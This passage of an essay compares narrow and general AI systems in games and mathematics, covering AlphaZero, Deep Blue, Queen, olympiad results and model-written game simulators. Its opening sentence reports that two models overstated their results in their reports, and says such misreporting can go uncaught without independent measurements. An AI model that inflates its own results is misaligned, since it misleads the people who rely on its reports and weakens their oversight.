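The first two models also overstated their results in their reports. Epoch could catch this because it had the measurements, but a company that asks an agent for a five-year strategy would have only the agent's report.

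## Whether one success spreads to the whole class, and to which kind of system

Proponents of the two-condition view expect that once a general solver handles part of a class of tasks, it will soon handle the rest. This could happen because developers have a training recipe that works across the class and only needs to be rerun for each task, or because a single trained system can handle new tasks in the class with no further training. AlphaZero's recipe worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes, but each trained network could play only one of them.

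A recipe is enough for forecasting which tasks AI will eventually dominate. How quickly that happens depends on what each new run costs and how much people have to add for each task.

### From custom chips to a few thousand dollars

IBM's method hardly spread beyond chess. The company spent several million dollars on Deep Blue, which used 30 ordinary processors and 480 custom chips that could only generate and evaluate chess moves. It examined over 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that people had written for chess. That approach didn't work for Go, and almost 19 years passed between Kasparov's defeat at chess and Lee Sedol's at Go.

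AlphaGo, whose skill was mostly learned, used 48 of Google's specialised chips in the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero used four and beat that version 100–0. AlphaZero followed 21 months after Lee's defeat.

The amount of training the recipe needed varied a lot between games. On the same number of chips, AlphaZero trained about 35 times as long for Go as for chess. The recipe didn't cover games with hidden information, so AI didn't dominate Stratego until Ataraxos in 2025. Ataraxos cost under $8,000 to train, while DeepNash would have cost at least $3 million at the same prices, so the difference comes from better methods rather than cheaper chips.

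Better methods have mattered about as much as better hardware in chess too. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) tested Crafty, a competitive engine from 1996, on a desktop computer of that era. At one second a move, its rating was about 2000. A modern processor raised that by about 615 points, while modern programming techniques on the old computer raised it by about 720. Carlini also adapted Stockfish to the old computer and estimates that it would play at about 3300 in slow games, 500 points above Kasparov. But nobody could have built this engine in 1996, because developers trained its neural network on modern computers.

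Success spread quickly through board games with nothing hidden, but only after researchers had a method that needed nothing specific to one game. It didn't spread quickly through strategy games as a whole. Games with hidden information may reasonably count as a separate class, but if people draw the boundaries of a class after seeing what a method can do, no result could disprove the claim that success spreads to the whole class. To make the claim a real forecast, its proponents would have to say beforehand what the method needs and which tasks meet those needs.

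### What happens when the rules change

A trained system is much less flexible than the recipe used to train it. In Go, White gets extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. If a program trains with a komi of 6.5 and then plays a game with 7.5, a final position that Black used to win by half a point is now a loss by half a point. A network like AlphaZero's, which doesn't receive the komi as an input, would still evaluate such positions as wins for Black. Changing the komi in the simulator would correct the search only where it reached the end of the game.

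KataGo avoids this problem because its developers trained one network on several board sizes, rule sets and komi values, and gave it the current settings as input. Robotics engineers similarly vary the physics in a simulator. This approach works for variations the developers anticipated, but it falls well short of a general solver.

A program can do much worse because it lacks one rule, even if it gets nearly everything else right. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak to a small board game, so that the player with more material wins if the game reaches its length limit. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A program that searched without the tiebreak rule was right about at least 98% of the positions it considered, but it scored only 40.4% against an opponent with the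 full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them.

### The case for specialists

If each task needs its own training run, future AI might be a large collection of narrow systems. Drexler (2019) argued for something close to this in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected AI to become general as a growing set of services, including one that develops new services, rather than as a single agent that does everything. He thought that competition and optimisation push each system to focus on its task, and that the best way to build broad abilities is to combine focused ones.

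Drexler's specialized systems could have knowledge beyond their own tasks. A translation system, for example, can use extensive knowledge of the world and still only translate.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that researchers should aim for AI that can learn to beat humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks humans can't do. They want to measure progress by how fast it learns. They expect this to require specialisation because computing power is limited, and a system that uses all of it on one task should beat a system that spreads it over many. Training on several tasks at once can also make a network worse at each of them, if the tasks compete for capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They doubt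 that one AI that did this and also folded laundry would match a specialist at either task.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. This is weaker support than it sounds, because real problems often have structure. Suppose an algorithm is given the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and has to predict the next digit. If every sequence of digits were equally likely, predicting 1 would be right half the time, the same as guessing. But real sequences often have patterns, so predicting 1 is sensible. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is best at every conceivable problem, but not a single model that is very good at law, chemistry and programming, which have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

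They have to reconcile their argument with the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They agree with it but distinguish the developers' knowledge of a subject from the system's focus on it. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still do better if it trains only on proteins. AlphaZero fits this description well, since it was built with almost no human knowledge of chess and trained only on chess.

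The argument from limited resources also has an economic weakness. The developer of a general model can spread the cost over all its customers and tasks, while the developer of a specialist has to recover it from one task. A general model may therefore get so much more computing power that it outperforms the specialist even if it uses that power less efficiently.

### Chess, where specialists are far ahead

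In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against chess engines of different strengths and put the results on the rating scale of the chess website Lichess. The figure for Leela's network comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

| Player | Kind | Lichess rating |
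|---|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | Narrow system | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | Human | 2730 |
| Queen | Language model with Leela's network inside | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General model | 1822 |

Ratings from 32 games could easily be wrong by 100 points, but the gap between the general models and Leela is far larger. At these ratings, Gemini would score about one point in 100 games against Leela's network. Search makes engines much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for the full Leela engine, though these come from a list of engines and aren't directly comparable with Lichess ratings.

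A chess game is hard for a general model partly because one bad move can undo many good ones. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10%. In positions from human games, Gemini avoided a mistake 89% of the time. If that rate held independently for each of 40 moves, Gemini would have about a 1% chance of playing a whole game without a mistake. Queen avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time, which would give it about a 31% chance.

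General models have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model, o3, was rated about 758, only slightly above the average player. That study used a different scale, so the exact gain isn't known. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, which may have closed some of the gap.

Queen combines the two kinds of system by connecting Leela's network to a small language model. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the combination to choose moves and explain them. Over seven rounds, the model analysed the positions after its candidate moves, combined those analyses into an explanation of the original position, and trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. A version that had not gone through those rounds, and that received a written description of the board instead of Leela's network, lost all 32 games.

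Queen is still nearly 300 points weaker than the network inside it, so a player who only wants the best move is better off with the engine. But an engine doesn't explain its moves in words, and a student might prefer a slightly worse move with a reason. Queen's explanations aren't always right, though. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations on how well they used chess concepts and avoided false statements, and it gave Queen's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61.

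### Olympiad mathematics, where general models took over

In 2024, specialized AI systems were ahead of general ones at the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

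In 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The problems change every year, so 35 isn't strictly comparable with 28. Google's model was also partly specialised, with extra training on mathematical proofs and tips for olympiad problems in its instructions. But one model handled algebra, geometry and number theory, which had taken two systems the year before.

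In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's contest (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, July 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same (NDTV, *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, July 2026). General models have gone on to research mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

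This sequence counts against the expectation that narrow systems will dominate tasks with reliable scores. Proofs can be scored about as reliably as chess, so something else must explain why general models did so much better at proofs than at chess. The sequence doesn't prove that a narrow olympiad system would have lost, because nobody seems to have given one the resources that general models received.

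### Speed, knowledge and data

One difference is how many decisions a task requires and how quickly. AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of chess positions a second, and the table tennis robot Ace chooses a new movement about 30 times a second. A general model that writes hundreds of words of reasoning before it acts is too slow for this. It also wastes computation in chess, where Carlini's 1990s desktop computer can run an engine that would easily beat the general models in the table. Mathematicians, by contrast, will wait hours for a proof, so an answer can be slow and take a lot of computation as long as it is correct.

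The blog post *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, because the task breaks down into millions of simple steps. Chess needs more judgement, but a machine still benefits from being able to explore thousands of lines of play. Narrow systems have their largest advantage in tasks like these.

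Tasks also differ in how much knowledge from outside the task helps. The rules of chess fit on a page, and knowing history or biology doesn't help anyone find a better move. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can use an idea from any branch of mathematics, and a general model has been trained on text about all of them. On this account, narrow systems should do best at fast, self-contained tasks such as controlling a motor or playing a card game, and general models at slow tasks that draw on many subjects, such as legal research.

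Some work also has too few cases to train a specialist. There are few chief executives, and each decision they make depends on the company, its rivals and the wider economy. A system that does this work well will probably have learned most of its skills on other tasks.

### General models that build narrow systems

A general model can write a program to do a task instead of doing it directly. For example, it can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers by writing and running a line of code, or write a program that plays a game.

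Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tried this with ten games, including four they invented so that the language model couldn't have seen them. They gave the model the rules in ordinary language and records of a few random games, and it wrote a simulator. They tested the simulator against the records and sent any errors back to the model to fix. An ordinary search program then used the simulator to choose moves. The search program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading general model, in nine of the ten games. Aguilar Martín got a similar result in Connect Four, where search using a model-written simulator beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. The model calls for that study cost about $2.

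If this works widely, it could make success spread much faster, because writing a new simulator is part of the work that a recipe needs for each new task. The main difficulty is knowing whether the simulator is right. If a rule comes up in a share *r* of random games, *N* random test games will all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by *c*, the loss in win rate from not knowing the rule, to estimate the expected harm:

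*c* × (1 − *r*)^*N*

For the tiebreak, *r* was 2.5% and *c* was about 0.09. A test of 100 random games would miss the tiebreak about 8% of the time, and the expected loss would be less than one percentage point. If an equally important rule came up in one random game in 1,000, the same test would miss it 90% of the time, and the expected loss would be about eight percentage points.

Showing the model more examples didn't help, because it could turn the rules it was given into code but never worked out the missing one. Better tests did help in another game, which Aguilar Martín designed to have hidden information. A program with a faulty way of inferring the hidden facts passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. But this requires a competent player who knows the true rules, and a new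 real-world task may not have one.

More complicated games remain difficult. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave general models an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced programs that won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs. An hour is very little time for this, so the result is better evidence of what models can build quickly than of what they can build at all. Models that practised more against strong opponents during the hour generally did better.

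General models are already useful for adapting existing narrow systems. Carlini had language models write the code that got Stockfish running on the old computer. General models did the programming, but a narrow engine chooses the moves, so an account of which kind of system took over chess would have to credit both. Drexler's services that develop other services would work in much the same way. Narrow systems would remain in use even if general models built them all.
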